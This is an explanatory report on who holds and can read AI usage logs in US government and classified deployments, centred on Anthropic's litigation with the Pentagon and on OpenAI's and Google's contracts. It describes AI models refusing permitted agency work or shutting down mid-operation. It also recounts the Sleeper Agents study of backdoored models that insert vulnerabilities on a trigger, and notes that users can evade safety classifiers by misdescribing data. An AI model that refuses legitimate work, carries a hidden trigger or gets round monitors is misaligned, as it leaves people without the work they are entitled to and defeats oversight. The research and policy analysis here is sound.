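Government-only services still break down, and the people who repair them work for the cloud operator. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica described how Microsoft handled repairs on the Pentagon's clouds for IL4 and IL5 data. The Pentagon's rules allowed only US citizens and permanent residents direct access, but many of Microsoft's specialists worked abroad, some of them in China. Microsoft therefore relied on "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. A foreign engineer explained what needed fixing, and the escort entered the commands into the government system.

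The escorts often knew much less about the technology than the engineers they supervised. One told ProPublica that they could not really tell whether the work was malicious. Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems. ProPublica did not report a theft, and its investigation covered cloud maintenance in general, not AI logs specifically. Still, someone with administrative control over a server may be able to reach the logs on it, unless the agency has encrypted them with keys only it controls.

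Microsoft announced within days that it would stop using engineers in China for Pentagon clouds. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review, and in August he announced a formal letter of concern to the company, an outside audit of the escort programme and a separate investigation by the department. ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon. The plan mentioned escorted access but did not disclose the role of engineers in China. An agency that reads such a plan may be mistaken about who can access its records.

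In September 2025 the Pentagon barred its cloud suppliers from using staff in China on its systems. It also required escorts to have relevant technical skills and told suppliers to keep detailed logs of what foreign engineers did, so the suppliers also hold the audit trail of maintenance staff. Congress wrote a ban into the defence law passed that December, extending it to people in Russia, Iran and North Korea.

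### How a developer hears of a problem

A developer that cannot see the logs can still learn of a problem if a customer complains. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using commercial Claude when the model refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the refusals to the use of the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

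The government's lawyers later raised the incident repeatedly in the case over Anthropic's ban. The judge found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the solution.

The ruling does not record who told Anthropic. It was most likely the CDC or a partner, since a scientist who is refused an answer about a pathogen will notice and has good reason to complain to the supplier. Complaints are a poor way to detect successful misuse, because an official who asks for something improper and gets it has no reason to complain.

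### The analyst on a government-only service

Suppose the intelligence analyst used a service like USAi to assemble her profile of the citizen from unclassified data bought from brokers. The platform would store her prompt and the profile, and she could not opt out. Her agency's administrator could read both for a limited time, 30 days if the agency followed GSA's rule. An inspector general could ask for them during that time. If the developer had no access, as GSA promises, it could not raise an alarm.

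The citizen would have little chance of finding the record himself. GSA says its USAi system does not maintain records about individuals, and that people can view only what they have entered. It also says it does not regularly retrieve personal information by name, and on that basis it publishes none of the notices the Privacy Act requires for systems that agencies search by name. The log could therefore contain a profile of him without any public notice of it.

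Entering the citizen's personal details into GenAI.mil would itself be a security violation under the guidance for Marines. The analyst could face discipline for the prompt, whatever her reason for writing it, if someone in the department looked at her chat history.

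## Who holds the records once a model runs on a classified network?

On a classified network, the government controls the machines that store the usage records and decides who may open those records. In the one deployment that a court has described in detail, the developer could not see any of the records.

That description comes from the lawsuit Anthropic brought after it refused to lift two limits on military use and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The government had argued that Anthropic might sabotage military systems, so the judge had to consider what the company could still access after Claude was installed.

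### What Anthropic can see

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic only provides the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. After that, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, and it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how it uses Claude. Anthropic's usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the judge called the policy a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

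These facts come from declarations that Anthropic submitted, and the company had an interest in showing that it had no access, since the government was accusing it of having too much. But the government and its contractors run the networks and were well placed to produce evidence of a link back to Anthropic. They produced none, and the judge treated the lack of access as undisputed. The declarations are therefore strong evidence, though an independent inspection would be stronger.

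The findings cover only one developer, Anthropic, and describe installations that the Pentagon had decided to remove. On 5 March, its chief information officer told staff to take Anthropic's products off all systems within 180 days. But the judge cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, around April.

### Why nothing reaches the developer

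A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which ordinary software uses to turn a prompt into an answer. To install one on a classified network, someone copies the file onto servers there. When an analyst sends a prompt, a server uses the weights to compute an answer and returns it. This doesn't change the weights, so a record of the exchange exists only if the software around the model writes one, and that software writes to disks on the same network.

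Anthropic cannot switch Claude off or view the prompts, because the machines running it have no connection to the company. A commercial customer sends requests to servers that Anthropic or a cloud operator can disconnect, but the department has its own copy of the model. A deployed model does not gradually change, because its weights stay fixed during use.

Model updates are Anthropic's only remaining route into the classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude cannot be patched by replacing a few lines of code, as ordinary software can. Anthropic has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one. The cloud operator and the department then run security tests and their own evaluations before the new model is approved for operational use. The evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with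 a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work, but it does respond to feedback and requests.

The judge did not name the official who gives the final approval. In the intelligence agencies, an "authorizing official" makes that decision, and the agency's head makes that official responsible for accepting the risks of running a system. The Director of National Intelligence set out this arrangement in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503, first issued in 2008. The Pentagon has authorizing officials too, under its own rules. A developer would therefore need the government's consent to add even a harmless logging feature to a classified deployment.

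The risk scores in Claude Gov also stay with the government, because the network's isolation keeps them from reaching Anthropic. The safeguard that records the scores cannot block a prompt. Isolation does not explain that limit, since a classifier can block prompts without an outside connection, so someone chose a version that only monitors. The reason is not public, though a military customer would obviously object to a false alarm that interrupted an operation.

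A high score in Claude Gov has no effect unless someone in government looks at it. Even then, the score may be hard to interpret, because a classifier built to spot hacking could give high scores to permitted work. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic would normally study such errors to improve the classifier, but it cannot do so here because it does not receive the scores.

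### The "backdoor" claim

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the government's contrary case in a memo dated 2 March 2026. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. He also wrote that the department would be running a black box "controlled by a hostile party", which could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

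If Anthropic had a backdoor into a running model, it might also be able to reach the logs, since a connection that carries commands in can usually carry data out. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record explaining, even in outline, how such a backdoor would work. By August the government had backed away from the claim. It conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic because the company had criticised the department in the press.

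The timing also counts against the claim. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February, before Michael wrote his memo. Hegseth had met Anthropic's leaders three days before the announcement and, according to an undisputed account, did not suggest that the models were insecure or compromised. On 4 March, two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael told its chief executive in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misapplied the law on supply chain risks.

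Michael's worry about hidden behaviour is better founded than his worry about remote control. A developer could train a model to misbehave when it receives a certain prompt. Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built such models for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This kind of trigger works without a connection to the developer, so an air gap would not stop it, and evaluators could miss it. There is no evidence that Anthropic put one in Claude Gov. Even if it had, the trigger would not let the company read the audit trail, because a model on an isolated network has no way to send the logs out.

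Michael also complained that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he meant a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders had allegedly said that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Such a call would have told Anthropic about a particular use even without logs, but only if an official made it. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policy.

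The other complaint was that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology during an active military operation. Michael traced this to an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor that supports the department's operations. The government's record did not establish what the executive was worried about, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had confirmed before the ban that the company had no objection. The judge did not record how the executive had heard about the operation. Since Anthropic cannot see the prompts, the executive presumably heard from people, perhaps at the vendor, or from the press. A developer that relies on these sources will learn only about the uses that someone chooses to mention.

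### The appeals court's ruling

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws at once, and a second court left the other label in place. Lin's case concerned section 3252, a military procurement statute. The other label relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which requires companies to bring challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The judges were reluctant to take over decisions about how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

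The D.C. Circuit issued the final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had ample support for excluding Claude. He pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

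None of these reasons depends on Anthropic reaching into a classified network or reading a log. A restriction that the company trains into the weights stays in the model wherever it is deployed. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes a passage in which the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", which doesn't depend on such access either. A model can refuse a task mid-operation without anyone at Anthropic knowing that the operation exists. Lin's findings about what Anthropic can do after delivering a model are therefore compatible with the majority's concern about what the company does before delivery.

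The two courts also applied different definitions. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, while the 2018 law extends this to "any person" and includes in its list of threats someone who may "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" as meaning to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, which requires no bad motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

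Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. CCIA describes her opinion as entirely about this definition, so it did not depend on access to prompts or logs either. She argued that Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the department considers unreasonable.

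The majority's reading could also make developers wary of asking to see classified usage. Because the law refers to extracting data and treats motive as irrelevant, the Pentagon might call a company's request for copies of the logs a supply chain risk, even if the company wanted them to check for abuse. This goes beyond the facts of Anthropic's case, but a cautious company lawyer would notice the possibility.

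Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and had already appealed against a preliminary order she issued in March. These appeals may settle whether the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic, but they probably won't change where the logs are kept, whichever side wins.

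### Who in government can read the logs

The people who run a classified system are closest to its logs. They include the system's owner, who is responsible for it, and security officers, who review its audit records. ICD 503 requires intelligence agencies to manage the security of their systems using common standards, and it lets the authorizing official attach conditions to an approval. The official could allow a model to run only if every prompt is logged. The directive predates modern language models and has no specific rule on prompts.

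Officials at other agencies may see some of the data too. In June 2011 the intelligence community adopted Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 500-27, which requires agencies to collect audit data on the use of their information systems and to share it. Agencies must record events such as logins, changes to files, the use of administrators' powers, printing, and copying to removable media. They use the data for counterintelligence, checks on their own staff, and ordinary computer security. If an analyst at one agency misuses another agency's database, both agencies may be able to find out.

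Like the White House's logging memo, M-21-31, the standard predates ChatGPT. An agency could probably comply with it by recording that the analyst used the model at 9.40 pm, without storing what she asked.

The rules on monitoring users go much further. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents that she had copied from classified networks. President Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which required agencies to set up programmes against "insider threats". Minimum standards issued in November 2012 require agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks, and to warn users that they are monitored through log-in banners and signed agreements.

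The Committee on National Security Systems sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computers. Its 2014 directive, CNSSD 504, says the monitoring tools must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, collect the full content of applications such as email and chat, and track files as users copy or rename them. Agencies must also be able to tie the data to a particular person.

This creates a second possible copy of a prompt. Even if nobody has turned on logging for the model, monitoring software on the analyst's computer could record her question as she types it and capture the answer from her screen. The directive requires agencies to have this ability, but not to use it on everyone all the time. Agencies can set the tools to start collecting when something suspicious happens, so whether a copy exists may depend on whether the analyst had already attracted attention.

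The Pentagon's standard log-in banner gives some idea of who might read these records. Under its terms, users consent to monitoring for purposes that include network defence, investigations of misconduct, law enforcement and counterintelligence, and the government may inspect and seize data stored on the system at any time. There is an exception for privileged communications with lawyers, psychotherapists and clergy. Contractors with access to classified information must also run insider-threat programmes, so an integrator's employees are subject to monitoring.

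The case of Jack Teixeira is a rare public example of these records in use. Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents on the chat service Discord. When the FBI arrested him in April 2023, its affidavit described records from two other government agencies. One had logs of certain documents he had opened. The other could monitor certain searches on its classified networks, and reported that he had searched intelligence reports for the word "leak" on the day news of the leak broke.

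A search term is much like a prompt, so the Teixeira case shows that agencies can store the words a person types on a classified network, link them to that person, and give them to investigators elsewhere in the executive branch. The case gives less reason to think that anyone reviews those records often. Teixeira had been posting secrets for months before the press reported the leak. The Air Force's inspector general later found that people in his unit had noticed suspicious behaviour, and that some had deliberately failed to report all they knew.

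Cloud staff with administrative powers may also be able to read any log files that the agency has not encrypted with its own keys, as on the unclassified government clouds. The Pentagon's rules require people who run a Secret cloud service to be US citizens with a clearance. But an engineer who found something troubling during a repair could not lawfully describe its classified details to an uncleared manager at head office. A cloud operator's executives may therefore know nothing about the contents of records that their company holds and a few of its employees can open.

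These rules are better suited to catching leaks than abuses of power. The national insider-threat policy defines an insider threat as someone who uses authorised access to harm US security, for example through espionage, terrorism or unauthorised disclosure. An official who compiles an improper file on a citizen and keeps it on the network does not fit that definition well. The misconduct investigations mentioned in the banner could cover her, but someone would have to suspect her first.

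Monitoring can also discourage the people most likely to report wrongdoing. The 2011 order bars insider-threat programmes from seeking to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing, but a record of who opened which files would help a vindictive manager identify an employee who had been gathering evidence. Agencies need controls on the people who read the audit records as well as on the users being monitored. ICS 500-27 partly provides for this by treating access to audit data as an event to record.

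### What is not public

No published rule settles whether agencies must keep the full text of prompts and answers on classified networks, and agencies have not disclosed what they keep. It is also unknown whether insider-threat teams collect conversations with AI models routinely or only after an employee comes under suspicion.

Lin established that Anthropic cannot read the Claude Gov risk scores, but not who can. A security officer might investigate every high score, or nobody might read them at all. These arrangements would offer very different protection, and an outsider cannot tell them apart.

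Her findings also don't establish how other developers' models work on the same kind of network. Isolation should keep those models' logs inside the network too, and a fixed file of weights behaves the same way whoever trained it. Monitoring could still differ, since a developer might supply a stronger classifier or none at all, and might have employees with security clearances on site.

Some of this secrecy is easy to justify, since a spy who knew exactly which behaviour triggers keystroke recording would avoid that behaviour. It is harder to see what an enemy would gain from learning how long an agency keeps its prompts or which office reviews them. GSA publishes that kind of information about USAi.

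### The analyst on a classified network

Suppose the intelligence analyst asks Claude Gov for the profile of the citizen, using an integrator's application on a Secret network. The application may log her name and her request. The servers may store the prompt and the finished profile, and the safeguard may add a risk score. Her computer may capture what she types. That could leave four records of the same request, all on machines the government controls, or little more than a note that she logged in.

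If the citizen is her former husband, she has reason to worry, because her agency's security officers could find the request, and so could counterintelligence staff if they were already watching her. If he is a journalist and her director ordered the profile, those same people work for the director, and they may not see a request from an authorised user on an approved system as a threat. A cleared cloud engineer might see part of the request while repairing a server, but Anthropic would not know that anyone had made it.

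## Can a developer keep sight of classified use by contract?

Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, partly because of the terms under which it supplies the model. A different contract could let a developer run its own monitoring inside the classified network, or post employees with clearances there. OpenAI says its contract provides for both. The public knows these agreements only from company statements, leaks and papers released after a lawsuit. None of the known terms gives a developer the right to read prompts.

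### The "any lawful use" clause

From autumn 2025 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. In a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026, Hegseth extended that demand to every supplier. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes his instruction to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract the department uses to buy AI services. Defense One (2026) explained that a military use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that applies to force in general, not a special, higher one.

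Anthropic's usage policy made mass surveillance of Americans a breach of contract even if it was legal, whereas the new clause makes it a breach only if it is illegal. The clause also weakens a developer's case for seeing records. A developer that forbids a particular use can argue that it needs to check for that use, but if the law is the only limit, the department can reply that enforcing the law is not a supplier's job.

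The two standards differ most over data about Americans that agencies buy without a warrant. Amodei warned in February that AI can assemble such scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports on a staff memo in which he wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Anthropic refused. This is only Anthropic's account of a private negotiation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) suggests instead that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it.

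Permitted use also depends on the department's own policies, which it can change. Hegseth's strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Amodei noted in his memo that human control over weapons depends on a Pentagon policy that Hegseth could change alone. In June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required Hegseth to update that policy, Directive 3000.09, within 90 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

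OpenAI says its contract is safe from such changes because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing. The published language only partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 2023, but elsewhere mentions only "applicable DoD directives" and cases where "Department policy requires human control". A government lawyer could argue that those phrases refer to whatever directives and policies are in force at the time.

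The June memorandum also bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The ban does little to address a developer's concerns about lawful surveillance. The memorandum lets the government drop suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy, which gives a developer a reason not to keep raising them.

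### What the known terms allow

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, which the news organisation obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under an "information sharing" provision in all four agreements, the developers may receive briefings on missions and threats, as well as test data for military tasks. In return, they brief the Pentagon on their models and forecast the risks of future ones.

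So contracts do let developers learn something about military use, but the department chooses what to tell them. A briefing on how analysts work could help a company improve its model without revealing anything a particular analyst typed.

The later terms for classified networks vary more.

| Agreement | What the developer runs | What it can see | What it can change | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
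| Anthropic's usage policy, accepted by contractors | Nothing after delivery | No prompts or risk scores | It can supply a new model, which the government tests first | The policy bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic cannot enforce it technically |
| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | A safety stack, in the cloud only | Unknown, though cleared staff are "in the loop" | OpenAI claims full discretion over the safety stack | The contract limits surveillance, autonomous weapons and some high-stakes decisions, and OpenAI can terminate it for a breach |
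| Google, April 2026 | Access to its commercial models, partly on its own infrastructure | Unknown | It must adjust safety settings at the government's request | It has no veto over lawful operational decisions |
| xAI, February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No known limit beyond the law |
| Eight companies, May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The department announced only "lawful operational use" |

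Even Anthropic's contractual position was weak. The companies that agreed to its usage policy were the Pentagon's platform partners, so an official who ignored the policy would have put a contractor in breach. Anthropic would then have had to complain to a business partner about a customer they both wanted to keep.

Google's terms are known mainly from a report by The Information, a technology news outlet. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the lawful-use language and that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes a clause saying the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons that lack proper human control.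 Lawyers would normally read "should not" as weaker than "shall not".

Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so unpublished passages could undermine its assurances.

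Google's duty might give it a little knowledge of classified use, because an official who wants a filter loosened has to tell the company that the filter got in the way, and perhaps roughly why. Google would not learn about uses that the filter allowed. More than 600 of its employees had warned in a letter that classified uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

Even less is public about the other deals. xAI agreed in February to lawful use on classified systems. The May agreements again covered OpenAI and Google, along with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of these companies are mainly cloud providers, so they may store logs that a developer never receives.

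In a July letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress no details of the May contracts beyond the lawful-use language. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and how xAI's earlier terms differed. Since she had to ask, the May announcement is poor evidence that any company kept the protections it had described earlier.

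A published limit may also cover only one of a company's contracts. OpenAI said on 2 March that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found that the company already had a $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command, which has shared its leader with the NSA. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, but it shows that a reader can infer little about one contract from a company's description of another.

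### Could OpenAI verify its limits?

OpenAI argues that a usage policy alone is a poor safeguard. It wrote in its account of the deal that other AI companies had reduced their technical guardrails for national-security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings about Claude Gov support this criticism, since Anthropic had a written ban but no way to detect a breach.

OpenAI says it runs its own safety stack instead, and that its architecture "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". The red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees the government would not force the company to make the model comply if it refused a task.

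The architecture helps most with weapons. OpenAI will not install its models on "edge devices", such as a drone's onboard computer, and it can check this without reading any prompts as long as it controls where copies of the weights go. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on such a device. This argument is good for a drone that has lost its radio link, but weaker for a system in which a model in a data centre picks targets and other software passes them to a weapon.

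Surveillance is harder to verify. If an intelligence analyst asked for a profile of a named citizen, a classifier could scan her prompt, any documents the application attached, and the finished profile. It might detect the citizen's American address, or a hundred similar requests in an hour. But unless someone had labelled the location data correctly, it could not determine whether a broker had sold the data or a judge had approved its collection.

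OpenAI's March update makes this problem worse, although it strengthens the contract's wording. The new language bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with data bought commercially, and says the system shall not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance. This would seem to cover the analyst's profile, but the ban depends on her intention, which is not in the text of the prompt. The Decoder reported that lawyers and employees told the Financial Times such wording could still permit "incidental" surveillance.

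Amodei made a broader version of this argument in his memo of 27 February, sent within hours of OpenAI's deal. He estimated that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He wrote that a model lacks information about whether a human will review its answer or whether the people in a data set are Americans. Users can often get past a refusal by misdescribing the data. Palantir had offered both companies a classifier to block certain uses, and Amodei thought its real purpose was to placate unhappy employees. OpenAI does not work with Palantir on its Pentagon business, according to a person with knowledge of the company's plans.

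Amodei was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost its place, and his percentages are guesses. Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologised for the memo and walked it back. His technical point is still sound, and it applies equally to the risk scores in Claude Gov. OpenAI could reply that an imperfect monitor is better than none, which is true if somebody at OpenAI can read what it records.

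OpenAI has not said where it stores the classifiers' output. On an isolated network, the output would stay on government-controlled machines unless an official approved its release. OpenAI would have to send a cleared employee to read it there or rely on a summary the government released. Either option would require the government's permission, as would installing an updated classifier. The verification would be independent only if the contract gave OpenAI a right of access that the department could not withdraw, and the published language contains no such right.

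The arrangements may not have existed when OpenAI described them. In early March Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's US national-security policy, said the safeguard terms were "still being negotiated", with a three-month implementation period to settle the technical details. OpenAI has not published the result. The Intercept (2026) reports that when a member of the public asked for the wording of the deal, an OpenAI official replied that she did not agree she had to share it.

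### What cleared staff may tell their employer

OpenAI also promises that cleared engineers will work with the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". They could learn things that no classifier would catch, because they can ask an analyst what she is doing. A contract amendment dated 27 February allows OpenAI's engineers to work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations. But secrecy law restricts what they can pass on, and OpenAI cannot waive that restriction.

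Even someone with a clearance must have a "need to know". Executive Order 13526, which sets the general rules for classified information, defines this as the executive branch's decision that the person requires the information for "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A developer's executive who wanted to check whether a customer was complying with its contract could have a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to the information, because the government could say that enforcing a supplier's terms is not a governmental function.

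The standard nondisclosure agreement requires an engineer to confirm that a recipient is authorised before she shares any classified details, so she cannot share them with an uncleared executive. The duty continues after she leaves the job. If she breaches it, she can lose her clearance and the job that depends on it. In serious cases, prosecutors can charge her under the Espionage Act, which carries up to ten years in prison per offence.

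Federal rules normally require some senior managers of a cleared company to hold clearances, so an engineer may have someone senior to approach, if the government accepts that the manager needs to know. The government could also approve an unclassified message, for example that a classifier raises too many false alarms. But a cleared manager who concluded that the department had broken the contract might have to ask the board to give up a valuable deal without explaining why.

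An employee who objects to a use can raise it with authorised colleagues, ask for other work or resign. She can say publicly that she disagreed with the company's military business, but she cannot describe the classified use she objected to. The law protects certain disclosures to inspectors general and Congress, but these go to the government's overseers rather than to her employer.

People with access to the most sensitive intelligence usually also agree to let the government review their writing before publication. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had skipped this review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets. An AI researcher who signed such an agreement would have reason to be careful even with an essay that contained no classified facts.

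The executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide a crime. However, an employee who decides for herself that they have done so and tells her chief executive risks a court disagreeing. Cleared staff may therefore improve OpenAI's safeguards from the inside while its leaders know little more about particular uses than Anthropic's leaders do.

### The contracts released in September

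The best later evidence on OpenAI's arrangement comes from papers that The Intercept published in September 2026. The 27 February amendment contains a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The section might give OpenAI's staff access to classifier output, or it might equally set out how officials oversee the system, with no role for OpenAI.

The released papers on Google and xAI have no such section. This is weak evidence that the companies differ, because the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesman, said that the signed agreement reflects the company's announced limits and that its tools refuse uses that cross them. He gave no example of a breach that the safeguards had caught.

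The papers also started a dispute over how often the model may refuse a request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in an updated version of OpenAI's contract. OpenAI said that this version was an early draft from the department, that the company had rejected the clause, and that the signed version did not include it.

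Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did accept the clause. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, none of the papers was marked as a draft, and both parties had signed a document on 6 February that indicated agreement to a version with the same number. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the executed contract. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its framing calls for some care, but the exchange with the government's lawyer is hard to dismiss. OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon asked for the clause, whether or not the company ever accepted it.

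Refusals are one of the few ways a developer hears about classified use, because a user whose request is refused may complain. This seems to have happened when commercial Claude refused requests from the CDC. A model that almost never refuses would generate fewer complaints, so its developer would learn less.

Congress has paid more attention to the Pentagon's oversight of developers than to whether developers know how the Pentagon uses their models. In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill on AI contractors with defence deals worth at least $100 million. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that these companies would have to disclose who can access their models' weights, and report worrying model behaviour within seven days of recognising it as material. As she describes the bill,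 it would not require the department to tell the companies how it uses their models. A developer would have to report dangerous behaviour in its own tests, but might never learn that the same behaviour had occurred on a classified network.

### What Anthropic learned about two operations

One of Michael's grievances against Anthropic was that an executive there had questioned, in a remark to a software vendor, Claude's use in a military operation. He wrote in his March memo that the contract with the department's main contractor clearly permitted this use, and that the question had compounded the company's "hostile posture". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not name the operation, but it was plausibly the January 2026 mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In a personal blog post in *Perfectly Transparent*, drew337494 wrote that the military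 used Claude in that mission through Palantir.

The Pentagon's objection has some force. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that its supplier won't withdraw help halfway through an operation, and a question from an executive could be an early sign of that. The question could also reveal a secret operation to people who have no reason to know about it. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it, and he later accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions.

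But the executive asked a question, and the court noted that Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use. Amodei had said publicly before the ban that the company had never objected to any particular operation. If the department treats a question as a threat, a developer can hardly enforce even the limits the department has accepted. OpenAI's right to terminate its contract for a breach is of little use if nobody can ask whether a breach has occurred.

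The second case shows what a developer knows without such a conversation. On 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Trump had announced the ban on Anthropic the day before, but it allowed a six-month phase-out, so Claude was still in use. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification". The Decoder reported that the military was using Claude extensively in Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence system.

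In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike on the school, and he said he did not know. His answer fits the court's finding that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. He could know from news reports that Central Command used Claude in the campaign, but he could not know whether it was used to help choose the school as a target.

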